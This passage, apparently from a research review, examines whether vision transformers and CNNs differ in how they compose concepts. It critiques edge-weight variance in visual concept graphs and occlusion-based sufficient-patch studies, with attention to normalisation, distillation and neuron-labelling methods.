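| Concepts, CLIP-ResNet50 | 11.085 | 7.468 | 5.702 | 2.383 |
| Branching factor, ResNet50 | 5.484 | 4.945 | 2.799 | 2.915 |
| Branching factor, CLIP-ResNet50 | 6.824 | 4.141 | 2.754 | 1.574 |
| Mean edge weight, ResNet50 | 0.414 | 0.554 | 0.476 | 0.917 |
| Mean edge weight, CLIP-ResNet50 | 0.417 | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.634 |

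The mean edge weights are similar in the first three layers but far apart in the last, at 0.917 and 0.634. Kowal and colleagues suggest that CNNs trained on ImageNet may be less compositional at the end, because both object and background concepts strongly affect their outputs. Both networks here are built mainly from convolutions, so being a CNN doesn't by itself determine how strong the final links are. The table leaves out the variance, which is the most important measure here, so we can't tell whether CLIP-ResNet50 would resemble the transformers on it.

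ResNet50 averages almost three concepts in the table, so "about two concepts" is a loose description. All eight concept counts equal a whole number divided by 47 (139/47 = 2.957 and 112/47 = 2.383, for example), so they probably cover 47 classes, not 50. The final layer's branching factors fit the same pattern (137/47 = 2.915 and 74/47 = 1.574). If these count the links to the class, 137 of ResNet50's 139 final concepts kept their link after the significance test, but only 74 of CLIP-ResNet50's 112 did. About a third of CLIP-ResNet50's final concepts would then have had no effect that the test could distinguish from neutral. Removing links also affects the variance, because a graph with only one remaining link has a variance of zero, however unequal the concepts were before the test.

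### Why the graphs end with about two concepts

The final layers may converge on an object and a background partly because the silhouette method always divides each photograph into at least two regions. In ResNet50 and VGG16, the final segments cover 47.9% and 46.8% of the image on average, or about two regions per image, which is close to the minimum. The obvious way to divide most photographs of an object in two is to separate the object from the rest. A network that encodes the scene as a whole could therefore still appear to have one concept for the object and another for the background.

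The averages for MViT and ViT-b, 50.1% and 54.1%, are slightly too high for this account. If every photograph is cut into at least two pieces, the pieces can't cover more than half of it on average. Perhaps the averages leave out segments from pruned clusters, or maskSLIC sometimes returns fewer regions than the number chosen with the silhouette method. The whole-image concepts in ViT-b's snowmobile graph are consistent with the second possibility.

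Two regions per photograph also don't have to produce two concepts per class. With about 100 segments, the pruning formula appears to require at least nine members per cluster, so as many as eleven concepts could survive. Only two or three do, which suggests that most of the clusters are small. Three clusters of nine would contain 27 segments, so the method could discard nearly three quarters of the segments and still report three concepts. "About two concepts" therefore means about two patterns common enough to pass the threshold, and the layer may well encode rarer ones too.

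A good control would be to run the whole procedure on networks with random weights. If untrained networks also ended with about two concepts per class, that result would be weak evidence of what the trained ones had learned. Kowal and colleagues don't report such a control. Its absence affects the results for both CNNs and transformers, so it weakens the claim that they converge more than the claim that their final links differ.

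### What the final edge weights measure in ResNet50

The difference in variance may also come from the calculations that follow the last probed layer, a possibility that Kowal and colleagues don't discuss. In the standard ResNet50, these are only average pooling and one linear layer, as PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet* confirms, so the logit of class $c$ is

$$z_c=b_c+\sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j}a_{ijk}$$

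where $a_{ijk}$ is the feature in channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the 7×7 grid, and $w_{ck}$ and $b_c$ are the weights and the constant of the linear layer. The derivative of $z_c$ with respect to $a_{ijk}$ is $w_{ck}/49$. The sensitivity to a CAV with components $v_{ijk}$ is then

$$S=\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j,k}w_{ck}\,v_{ijk},$$

which is the same for every photograph, so a single CAV can only score 0 or 1.

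Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *E-TCAV* for any layer followed only by an affine calculation (a linear one plus a constant), and their experiments illustrate it. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, then used thirty CAVs per layer to test how neckties affected the "not blond" class. The last stage of ResNet50 had an average score of 0.967 with a standard deviation of 0.183, which is what 29 ones and one zero would give. The last stage of Inception v3, another CNN, had an average of 0.533 and a standard deviation of 0.507, which fits 16 ones and 14 zeros. In DenseNet121, where a nonlinear step follows the last convolutional layer, the average was 0.452 and the standard deviation was 0.340, too small a spread for scores of only 0 and 1.

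Each final edge weight in the VCC of ResNet50 is probably an average over the twenty sets of random images, in which case the mean of 0.917 implies that around 18 of the 20 CAVs had a positive sensitivity. If each weight came from a single CAV, it would be either 0 or 1, and a mean of 0.917 would require about one link in twelve to have a weight of 0. The variance over all the links would then be 0.917 × 0.083 ≈ 0.076, well above the plotted range. The variance within each graph could be lower, but only if the zeros were concentrated in a few classes.

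An average like this measures how consistently the sign stays the same across different sets of random images. Suppose that $S$ follows a normal distribution across these sets, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected weight is then $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $\mu/\sigma$. If this ratio is 6 for the truck and 3 for the road, the weights are 1.000 and 0.999, and their variance is practically zero. ResNet50 could therefore treat the truck as much more important than the road even though their edge weights are almost the same.

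The significance test narrows the range further. With twenty scores of 0 or 1, a t-test at the 5% level can distinguish the average from 0.5 only if at least fifteen scores are the same. If the truck and the road both raise the logit, both weights must then lie between 0.75 and 1, so their variance can't exceed 0.0156, about half of the plotted range. The variance in ResNet50 can be higher only if some concepts raise the logit and others lower it.

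How the CAVs are trained also matters. When Aslam and colleagues replaced their usual classifier, a support vector machine, with the difference between the average features of the two sets of examples, the necktie score at ResNet50's last stage became 1 in all thirty runs. If the same happened in a VCC, the final edge weights would all become 1 and their variance would become 0, even though the network had not changed.

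All of this assumes that the software uses the gradient of the logit. If it instead uses the log probability of the class, as the comment in the TCAV code may imply, the sensitivity becomes $\sum_k p_k\,(S_c-S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the sensitivity of class $k$'s logit and $p_k$ its probability. This sensitivity varies between photographs. If a road concept favours "streetcar" over "tow truck" and "tow truck" over "snowmobile", the sensitivity for "tow truck" could be negative in a photograph where "streetcar" is the more probable alternative and positive in one where "snowmobile" is.

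### How much of the difference this could explain

In ViT-b, a single CAV can have a fractional score because another block apparently follows the last probed one. Kowal and colleagues' main text describes the probed layer as the last before the linear one, but they number it block 10, counting from 0, and the base model has twelve blocks. A step along one CAV might then raise the logit in, say, 60% of the photographs, giving a score of 0.6. With a standard deviation of 0.1 over twenty runs, that score would be 4.5 standard errors from the neutral value of 0.5 and would easily pass the significance test. Weights of 0.6 and 1 have a variance of 0.04, more than the whole plotted range, so the extra block could in principle account for the entire difference between ResNet50 and ViT-b.

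The CLIP result is consistent with this explanation. CLIP's ResNet ends with attention pooling instead of average pooling, according to the documentation of Faceswap, a face-swapping program that contains a version of the network. Its final scores can therefore be fractions, and its mean edge weight is lower than that of the standard ResNet50. But CLIP's training data and task also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pooling.

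VGG16 and MViT are harder to explain in this way. Kowal and colleagues list thirteen of VGG16's sixteen weight layers for the all-layer graph. The other three are fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them, so VGG16 can have fractional scores, yet Kowal and colleagues group it with the other CNNs on variance. In MViT, they probed the last of sixteen blocks. In the usual transformer design, only layer normalisation and a linear layer follow the last block. Layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the photograph, so the gradient varies somewhat, but most scores should still be close to 0 or 1. If MViT follows this design, its higher variance needs another explanation.

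Results from Aslam and colleagues give a rough idea of the effect of one extra block. They measured how much stripes mattered when ResNet50 classified animals such as zebras and tigers, and compared the scores at several layers with those at the average-pooling layer. Scores at the second-to-last block of the final stage differed from those at the pooling layer by an average of 0.068 when the CAV was trained with a support vector machine, and 0.338 when it was the difference of averages. If two edge weights were equal and one shifted by this much, the variance would rise by about 0.001 or 0.029. The effect could thus be negligible or as large as the plotted range, depending on how the CAV is trained. Kowal and colleagues specify only that they use a linear classifier. If it behaves like a support vector machine, the extra block probably explains little of the difference. But this estimate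 comes from one concept in a few classes, and a block of ViT-b may have a different effect from a block of ResNet50.

The objection is therefore strongest against the comparison between ResNet50 and ViT-b, and much weaker against the overall ranking of the five networks. But the ranking includes only two transformers, and there seems to be no independent replication. *Granular Concept Circuits* might have followed up the finding, but its review of earlier work describes the VCC only as a method for tracing concepts across layers and doesn't mention the difference between architectures.

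### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The easiest test, which would need no new training, is to calculate TCAV scores for ResNet50 one block before the end of its last stage, so that a nonlinear block follows the probed layer, as in ViT-b. If ResNet50's variance rose to ViT-b's level, the difference in variance would come largely from the choice of layer. If it stayed low, the two networks would be more likely to differ in how they use their concepts.

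Researchers could also give all five networks the same ending by freezing them, averaging the features of each one's last probed layer over all positions, and training a new linear layer to classify ImageNet photographs from these averages. Every CAV would then score 0 or 1 in every network. This would remove the unfair comparison, but edge weights would be an even poorer measure of importance because they would only measure how stable the signs were.

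It would be better to measure the size of each concept's contribution. At the penultimate layer, the class score is a linear combination of features. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) uses this to prove that several common importance measures are optimal there, judged by how the score changes when concepts are removed or added one by one. One of these measures multiplies each concept's gradient by the amount of the concept in the image. If all five networks ended in the same kind of linear layer, researchers could calculate how much of a "tow truck" logit comes from the truck and how much from the road. For example, if the truck contributed 9 and the road 3, the road's share would be a quarter, but edge weights of 1 for both would hide the difference. Repeating this for all fifty classes, with masks that mark which pixels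 belong to the object, would also give a count of background concepts instead of a single tow truck comparison.

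## Do transformers combine more parts of an image, and is attention the reason?

Several transformers keep more of their confidence than ordinary CNNs when parts of an image are missing, but attention doesn't seem to be the main reason. The best evidence is the occlusion study by Jiang and colleagues, which doesn't depend on edge weights. They found that ConvNeXt behaved much like the transformers even though it has no attention. Swin, which does have attention, lost most of this behaviour when they changed its normalisation, the step that rescales features inside a network.

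### Finding small sets of patches that are enough

Jiang and colleagues divide each photograph into a 7×7 grid, so each of the 49 patches covers about 2% of it. They blur everything outside a chosen set of patches $N$ and check the probability $f_c(N)$ that the network gives to class $c$, its answer for the full image $I$. The set is a minimal sufficient explanation (MSE) if it keeps at least 90% of the original confidence and no smaller set inside it does:

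$$f_c(N)\ge 0.9\,f_c(I),\qquad \max_{n\subset N} f_c(n)<0.9\,f_c(I).$$

Suppose a network gives "tow truck" a probability of 0.80 for the full photograph. The patches with the crane, the cab and a front wheel form an MSE if the probability is at least 0.72 with those patches alone and below 0.72 with any smaller selection of them.

With 49 patches there are more than 500 trillion sets, too many to test. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced a shortcut that uses a beam search. It starts with the highest-scoring patches from a heatmap, which scores each region by its importance to the network's answer. It then extends each set by one patch in several ways, keeps only the extensions with the highest confidence, and repeats this until the sets reach 90%. Jiang and colleagues keep five sets at each step. With a beam search on VGGNet, Shitole and colleagues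 found that about 80% of ImageNet's validation images had an MSE of ten patches or fewer, a fifth of the picture.

Jiang and colleagues next delete one patch at a time from each MSE, then a second patch from each of the resulting sets, and so on. They stop following a branch when the confidence falls below half of its value for the full image. They call the sets that stay at or above this threshold sub-explanations. In the tow truck example, the cab and the wheel together would be a sub-explanation if they gave a confidence of at least 0.40 without the crane. Many sub-explanations are a sign of compositional behaviour (a gradual fall in confidence), while few sub-explanations and several small MSEs are a sign of disjunctive behaviour.

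### What the thirteen networks had in common

Jiang and colleagues ran this procedure on the first 5,000 ImageNet validation images. For six of their thirteen networks, the averages per image were:

| Network | Type | MSEs | Patches per MSE | Sub-explanations (50% threshold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | CNN, newer training | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
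| ConvNeXt-T | CNN modelled on Swin | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| Distilled DeiT-S | transformer with a CNN teacher | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |

The networks fall into two groups by their number of sub-explanations, shown in the last column. ConvNeXt-T and the four transformers trained without a CNN teacher have between 2,408 and 7,268, while the other CNNs and the three distilled transformers have between 254 and 592. A network can have a high count without attention, since ConvNeXt-T has none and still has more than twice as many sub-explanations as DeiT-S. Attention also doesn't guarantee a high count, because distilled DeiT-S uses it and is in the lower group.

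The number of MSEs is harder to interpret. Jiang and colleagues describe most CNNs as having more and smaller MSEs than the undistilled transformers. The three newer ResNet50s do, but the older ResNet50 and VGG19 have fewer MSEs than any of those transformers. ResNet50-C2, a ResNet50 trained with modern data augmentation (random changes to the training photographs), has four more MSEs per image than the older ResNet50. So whether a CNN looks disjunctive depends heavily on how it was trained.

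More MSEs also don't necessarily mean more independent ways to recognise an object. If ten MSEs all include the crane, hiding the crane can make all ten fail. When Shitole and colleagues didn't allow MSEs to share any patches, their widest search found only one MSE per image for 79% of the images they tested on VGGNet. When they allowed one shared patch, the figure was 59%.

These figures are also averages over very different images. Jiang and colleagues note that all the networks use similar features in many images, and that any network can show either behaviour on a given image. In their appendix, the newer CNNs and distilled transformers need only two patches for up to 20% of images, compared with about 10% for the undistilled transformers.

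### Changing the filters, the windows and the normalisation

To find out why ConvNeXt and Swin had so many sub-explanations, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of each model with parts of the design changed. They first reduced how far information can travel in one step, by shrinking ConvNeXt's filters to 3×3 and Swin's attention windows to 4×4 in its first two stages. Sub-explanations fell by 42% in ConvNeXt and 41% in Swin. The figure for Swin may be slightly too high. Three Swin-Ts that they trained from different random starting weights averaged 6,349 sub-explanations, and the fall from that average is 33%.

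They then changed the normalisation, which in all three versions rescales a feature $a$ by the same formula:

$$\hat a=\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Training sets $\gamma$ and $\beta$, while $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are a mean and a standard deviation. Batch normalisation calculates them for each channel separately, using many images. Layer normalisation calculates them across all the channels of one image, and group normalisation does so within groups of channels. ResNet50 uses batch normalisation, while ConvNeXt and Swin normally use layer normalisation. For the versions with small filters or windows, the numbers of sub-explanations were:

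| | Layer | Group | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T-3 (convolution) | 3,090 | 7,477 | 673 |
| Swin-T-4 (attention) | 4,276 | 7,039 | 943 |

Batch normalisation reduced the number of sub-explanations by 78% in both networks compared with layer normalisation. The difference between the convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T-3, and the attention-based one, Swin-T-4, is much smaller. With the same normalisation, Swin-T-4 has at most 40% more sub-explanations, and with group normalisation it has 6% fewer. The two networks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention, but it suggests that attention is unlikely to be the main cause.

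Jiang and colleagues trained each version only once, and the count can vary a lot between training runs. Three runs of DeiT-S averaged 3,731 sub-explanations, with a standard deviation of 1,257. But chance is unlikely to produce nearly the same large fall in two different designs. The networks with batch normalisation were only half a percentage point less accurate, so they weren't simply worse classifiers.

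A useful experiment would be to replace batch normalisation in ResNet50 with layer or group normalisation. If the count rose from around 300 to several thousand, normalisation would explain most of the difference between ordinary CNNs and transformers. If the count hardly changed, the difference would depend on something else that ConvNeXt and Swin share, such as their training recipe.

### Distillation and VGG19

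Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, because distillation has a similar effect without changing the normalisation. With a CNN as teacher, the count falls from 2,408 to 468 in DeiT-S and from 3,862 to 334 in PiT-S, another transformer. In the repeated training runs by Jiang and colleagues, DeiT-S averaged 3,731 without distillation and 432 with it. The distilled versions' MSEs are also about two patches smaller. A set of six patches has a quarter as many subsets as a set of eight, so part of the fall in the count comes from the smaller sets.

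VGG19 is another possible exception, with only 330 sub-explanations. The original VGG design, from 2014, predates batch normalisation and has no normalisation of this kind. Later versions added batch normalisation, and Jiang and colleagues don't specify which one they tested. If they tested the original, a network can have few sub-explanations without batch normalisation. In that case, layer and group normalisation may raise the count, rather than batch normalisation lowering it. Their comparison of ConvNeXt and Swin versions doesn't show which explanation is right, because every version has some form of normalisation.

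### A few dominant channels

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation allows a few channels with very large values to dominate the prediction. If four channels have the values 1, 1, 1 and 9, layer normalisation, ignoring $\gamma$ and $\beta$, turns them into −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. Doubling the last value to 18 gives the same result, because the standard deviation grows with the large value.

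Batch normalisation treats the last channel on its own and, in a trained network, normally uses a fixed mean and standard deviation from training. Suppose these are 1 and 2, and covering half of a crane reduces the channel's response from 18 to 9. The normalised value then falls by more than half, from 8.5 to 4, whereas with layer normalisation it does not change. The contrast will be less extreme in real networks, which have hundreds of channels and many normalisation steps, but the example illustrates how losing one patch could matter more with batch normalisation.

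To look for this effect, they found the largest value of each channel in the last block for each image, averaged these values over the images and sorted the channels. In both ConvNeXt and Swin, the only architectures plotted, the top channels were much more dominant with batch normalisation than with the other two kinds. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the same change in training could produce dominant channels and fewer sub-explanations independently. Capping the largest channels in a trained network and counting the sub-explanations again would be a more direct test. Examining the channels of the distilled transformers would also help, because they have few sub-explanations despite layer normalisation.

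If a few channels dominate, their contributions are very unequal. Kowal and colleagues would expect this in a more compositional network, but Jiang and colleagues would expect it in a less compositional one. The comparison is loose because channels are not the same as discovered concepts. Still, although both studies call ResNet50 less compositional, its low count in the occlusion study doesn't independently confirm its low edge-weight variance.

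### How many sub-explanations can there be?

The sub-explanation counts depend strongly on the size of the MSEs. A set of $n$ patches has $2^n-2$ non-empty proper subsets, which is 62 for six patches, 254 for eight and 4,094 for twelve. Ten MSEs of six patches have at most 620 such subsets in total, but ConvNeXt-T, whose MSEs are similar in number and size, averages 5,360 sub-explanations. There are two likely reasons for the difference.

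One possible reason is that a few large MSEs contribute most of the total. A set of sixteen patches has 65,534 subsets, so one such set in every tenth photograph would be enough to account for the average if most of its subsets passed the threshold. Large MSEs do exist. Shitole and colleagues found that about a fifth of images needed between 11 and 49 patches in VGGNet, and Jiang and colleagues report in their appendix many images in which undistilled transformers have larger MSEs than newer CNNs. If this is the reason, the average reflects a minority of difficult photographs more than a typical one.

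The other possibility is that they counted the same subset more than once. The cab alone can result from deleting the crane and then the wheel, or the wheel and then the crane. Shitole and colleagues use a directed acyclic graph, in which both routes can lead to one node. Jiang and colleagues describe a tree, in which each route normally has its own node. They don't specify, in the main text or the appendix, whether they merged duplicates. A complete tree for six patches has

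$$6+30+120+360+720=1{,}236$$

nodes below the full set, not counting the empty set, compared with 62 distinct subsets. Ten such trees could have 12,360 nodes, so ConvNeXt-T's average would be possible even without large MSEs.

Counting the same subset more than once would keep the networks in the same order in simple cases but exaggerate the differences between them. Suppose one network keeps half of its confidence after losing any two of six patches, and another does so after losing any four. They have 21 and 56 distinct sub-explanations, a ratio of 2.7. A tree, which includes the repeats, gives 36 and 516, a ratio of more than 14. The 78% fall with batch normalisation could therefore correspond to a much smaller fall in the number of distinct subsets.

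MSE size alone probably doesn't explain that fall. ConvNeXt-T-3 has 9.31 MSEs per image with either layer or batch normalisation, and their average size is 6.56 patches with layer normalisation and 6.50 with batch normalisation. In the published version by Jiang and colleagues, the average size for Swin-T-4 changes only from 7.46 to 7.18 patches, and the number of MSEs rises from 8.11 to 9.40. However, the distribution of sizes can differ even when the averages are similar. Two MSEs of two and ten patches have the same average size as two of six patches, but they have 1,024 subsets in total instead of 124.

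This problem affects group normalisation more, because it makes the MSEs between one and two patches larger in both networks. Its high counts are therefore weaker evidence that confidence falls gradually. A better comparison would use MSEs of equal size and report either the share of distinct subsets that pass the threshold or the average confidence after removing one patch. Neither measure would grow automatically with the number of possible subsets.

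### Blurred and grey surroundings

The result also depends on what replaces the missing patches. Jiang and colleagues mainly used a blurred copy of the photograph, but they repeated the count for four networks with a uniform grey:

| Network | Patches per MSE, blur | Patches per MSE, grey | Sub-explanations, blur | Sub-explanations, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7.28 | 7.65 | 297 | 234 |
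| ConvNeXt-T | 6.14 | 6.98 | 5,360 | 769 |
| Swin-T | 8.01 | 6.99 | 7,268 | 1,374 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled) | 5.50 | 6.33 | 254 | 235 |

Swin-T has about 24 times as many sub-explanations as ResNet50 with blurred surroundings but only six times as many with grey ones. For ConvNeXt-T, the ratio to ResNet50 falls from 18 to 3. The three networks stay in the same order, but most of the gap depends on the blur. With grey surroundings, Swin-T's MSEs also become smaller than ResNet50's, so the claim that transformers need more patches no longer holds for this pair.

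Jiang and colleagues think that grey patches may disturb the networks by adding artificial edges. Alternatively, ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T may make better use of the information left in the blurred areas. A blurred tow truck still has its colour and rough outline, with a grey band of road below it. If the blurred picture alone kept half of the confidence, removing more of the sharp patches might never take the network's confidence below the threshold. Jiang and colleagues adjust for confidence on fully blurred images in another experiment but not in these counts. Repeating the normalisation experiment with grey surroundings would show whether the 78% fall also depends on blur.

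### Testing one network on another's regions

A network may need many parts of an image without needing the same parts as another network. To compare the parts themselves, Jiang and colleagues developed cross-testing. They use a method called iGOS++ to make a 28×28 heatmap of the regions that matter to one network. Starting from a fully blurred photograph, they restore these regions in order of importance and record a second network's confidence throughout. The insertion score $s$ is the average confidence over this process. They then rescale it so that networks with different typical confidences are comparable:

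$$\bar s=\frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

where $b$ is the second network's average confidence on fully blurred images and $t$ its average on the originals. A high score means that the second network quickly becomes confident when it receives the regions chosen for the first. Some of the scores were:

| Network tested | VGG19's regions | ResNet50's regions | ConvNeXt-T's regions | Swin-T's regions | DeiT-S's regions |
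|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| ResNet50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

ConvNeXt-T scores 0.823 on VGG19's regions, but VGG19 scores only 0.651 on ConvNeXt-T's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that older CNNs use fewer features and that these are probably a subset of the features newer networks use. If so, a newer network would recognise most of the features VGG19 uses, but VGG19 would miss some of the features that are enough for ConvNeXt-T to classify an image.

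Newer networks may also just handle incomplete images better. When the test used a grey background, ConvNeXt-T scored 0.709 on VGG19's regions, while VGG19 itself scored 0.617. Shared features alone can't explain why ConvNeXt-T did better than the network the regions came from. Training seems to matter too. ResNet50-C2 scores 0.772 on ConvNeXt-T's regions and ConvNeXt-T scores 0.803 on ResNet50-C2's, a gap of 0.03. The gap between the older ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T is 0.10.

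Jiang and colleagues combined all the scores into a two-dimensional map, in which networks of the same type lie close together. The individual scores don't always follow this grouping. Swin-T does better on regions chosen for VGG19 than on those chosen for DeiT-S, even though DeiT-S is also a transformer. But DeiT-S does much better than VGG19 on Swin-T's regions. A single score reflects both how similar two networks are and how useful the chosen regions are to networks in general. Subtracting the averages for each source of regions and each tested network from the scores would make the similarity easier to see.

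For comparison, Swin-Ts trained from different random starting weights score an average of 0.869 on each other's regions, below Swin-T's 0.943 on its own, so some of the difference between two networks comes from chance in training. Distillation brings the two families closer. ResNet50 scores 0.758 on the regions from DeiT-S but 0.844 on those from distilled DeiT-S.

Normalisation has less influence on the map. The versions of ConvNeXt and Swin with batch normalisation stay in the same groups as their layer-normalised counterparts, although they have far fewer sub-explanations. How well a network tolerates losing a patch therefore seems partly separate from which patches it uses. The two batch-normalised versions also score 1.237 and 1.106 on their own regions. A score above 1 means partly blurred pictures can give higher confidence than the originals, which fits the description of these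 networks as needing only a few strong cues.

### Later studies of sufficient regions

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, object that a set of patches can qualify as an MSE by keeping a share of the network's original confidence in a class, even if that class is no longer the network's top answer. This can happen when the original confidence is low.

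At the 90% threshold, this can only happen when the original confidence is at most about 0.56. Above that, an MSE leaves less than half of the probability for all the other classes combined. The objection is more serious for sub-explanations. If a network gives "tow truck" 0.80 for the full photograph, a sub-explanation may give it only 0.40 and another class up to 0.60. So a high count shows that the network keeps some confidence in the original class when patches are removed, but its top prediction may have changed.

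Kelly and colleagues instead look for a small set of pixels that preserves the top answer. Their tool, ReX, divides an image into four parts and covers different combinations of them with a constant value. It then subdivides the parts in the combinations that keep the answer. By repeating this from different starting divisions, it ranks the pixels by how much they contribute. Finally, it adds pixels in that order until the original answer returns. For three networks of each of five types, the average size of these sets was:

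| Type of network | Share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA (a large transformer) | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception (an older CNN) | 23.0–25.0% |

These sizes don't separate CNNs from transformers either, as the smallest sets belong to ConvNeXt-V2, a CNN, and EVA, a transformer. The ResNet and Inception networks normally use batch normalisation and the other three types use layer normalisation, so normalisation could explain the order. But the types also differ in size and training data, and Kelly and colleagues didn't vary the normalisation. They also didn't count sub-explanations, so their results don't test the main claim of Jiang and colleagues.

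The two studies may agree more than their summaries suggest, even though one finds small sets for EVA and some ViTs and the other finds that transformers need more patches. Kelly and colleagues cover the rest of the image with a constant value, which is closer to the grey version of the occlusion test than to the blurred one. In the grey version, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T also need fewer patches than ResNet50. A small set may therefore partly measure how well a network handles an artificial background.

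The locations of the pixels also differ. Kelly and colleagues measure overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 0 for sets that share no pixels and 1 for identical sets. ConvNeXt overlaps more with ViT (0.304) and EVA (0.287) than with ResNet152 (0.162), so it is closer to the transformers than to an older CNN on this measure too. The lowest overlap, 0.141 between EVA and Inception, is partly due to the difference in set size. Inception's set is so much larger that the coefficient would be only about 0.38 even if it contained all of EVA's pixels.

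*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) also reports that a small ViT and a small ConvNeXt often have different sufficient regions, although the regions preserve the predictions about equally well. But a photograph can have several sufficient regions, so a search for the best one may return the crane for one network and the cab for the other, even if both could recognise the truck from either part.

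## Do other ways of finding concepts show the same difference?

Other methods find a lot of overlap between the two kinds of network, and the differences they find aren't the ones Kowal and colleagues reported. ResNet50 has more texture concepts in its middle layers than the average of four vision transformers, and it has a few important concepts that a ViT of similar accuracy lacks. These studies don't count object and background concepts in the final layers, so they can't directly confirm or refute the tow truck comparison. They show that a transformer's concepts depend heavily on its training. A 2026 result also raises doubts about applying one concept method to both a ResNet and a ViT.

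### Labelling neurons with words

The neuron labels that Dorszewski and colleagues counted come from a method introduced by Oikarinen and Weng (2022) in *CLIP-Dissect*. It needs a set of photographs (113,305 in this case) and a list of words (the 20,000 most common in English). CLIP, the pair of networks trained on images and captions, rates how well each word fits each photograph. The method then finds the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly and chooses the word $c$ with the highest score. Leaving out a refinement that weights the photographs by rank, the score for neuron $k$ is

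$$\mathrm{sim}(c,k)=\log p(c\mid B_k)-\lambda\log p(c)$$

where $B_k$ is the neuron's set of top photographs, $p(c\mid B_k)$ is the probability that the word fits them, and $p(c)$ is the average of this probability over all neurons in the layer. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much a word loses for fitting many neurons. Suppose $\lambda=1$, "road" has a probability of 0.2 for this neuron and 0.1 on average, and "highway" has 0.1 and 0.01. The scores are log 2 and log 10, so the label is "highway", although "road" fits the photographs better.

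Dorszewski and colleagues sorted the 1,450 words that passed their quality threshold into categories such as colours, textures and materials, and objects and machines. Both kinds of network progress from colours to objects through their layers. In the middle layers, however, ResNet50 has a larger share of neurons for textures and patterns, while the vision transformers have more for objects and natural things.

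The figure for the transformers is an average over four ViTs that were trained in different ways, and their results differ too. One of them, MAE, learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images, and almost half of its middle-layer neurons have texture labels. ResNet50 learned from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the supervised ViT from a larger version, and a third network, DINOv2, from 142 million unlabelled images. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the ViTs further to classify blood cells, the share of colour and texture neurons rose and the share of object neurons fell. A texture difference between one ResNet50 and four ViTs may therefore reflect what the networks learned from rather than whether they use attention.

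The labels are also least reliable where the difference appears. Two raters checked whether Oikarinen and Weng's labels for ResNet50 matched the photographs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating was 0.815 for the first layer, but 0.550 for the second of the four stages and 0.640 for the third. The raters didn't check any labels for a ViT.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) suggests that ViTs have a similar problem. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's features as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In every layer of three ViTs, people found these entries easier to interpret than single neurons. The entries progressed from colours and lines to objects, as in CNNs. But the middle layers were harder to interpret than the early and late ones, and included entries for things like vanishing points or the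 space between two objects. A list of common single words is unlikely to capture such concepts well.

### Neurons for kitchens and highways

The word categories don't separate object concepts from background concepts, because a word doesn't show where in the photograph the concept lies. "Elephant" and "plant" are in the same category, although a plant is usually background in a photograph labelled "elephant". The category for places and buildings includes "library" and "cabin", but a building can be the labelled object, as in ImageNet's class "church".

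One finding by Oikarinen and Weng, however, fits poorly with the idea that transformers have few background concepts. They labelled neurons near the end of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and found that the most interpretable ones often stood for places, such as kitchens or highways. They thought this was interesting because ImageNet's labels mostly name objects.

This observation covers only the neurons with the best-fitting labels, and the method may favour places. It averages a CNN channel over all positions and compares the result with CLIP's description of the whole photograph, so it ignores where in the picture the neuron responds. A word for a scene describes a whole photograph well. If Oikarinen and Weng used the same photographs for the ViT as for ResNet50, those photographs included Broden, a dataset whose labels cover at least 267 kinds of place.

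A label can also name something that appears alongside the concept a neuron actually responds to. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, the method labelled one neuron "zebra" that probably responds to stripes, and another "underwater" that probably responds to blue. It missed a third neuron's response to white backgrounds. A "highway" neuron in the ViT could therefore respond to lorries or lane markings. ResNet50 also has neurons with scene-like labels, including "nursery". Oikarinen and Weng don't compare how common such neurons are in the two networks.

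The kitchen and highway neurons are evidence that a transformer can have background concepts, but not that it has more of them than a CNN. They may be compatible with the single background concept that Kowal and colleagues found for tow trucks in MViT. That concept came from fifty photographs of one class, while a neuron can be used for many classes. A cluster for the surroundings of tow trucks could combine the responses of a highway neuron and several others.

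### Four ViTs with different training

*Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva et al., 2024) tested the effect of training more directly by comparing four ViTs with the same architecture. One learned from ImageNet labels, one from captions (CLIP), and two from images alone (DINO and MAE). DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, learned to produce consistent outputs for differently altered versions of the same image, while MAE learned to fill in missing pixels.

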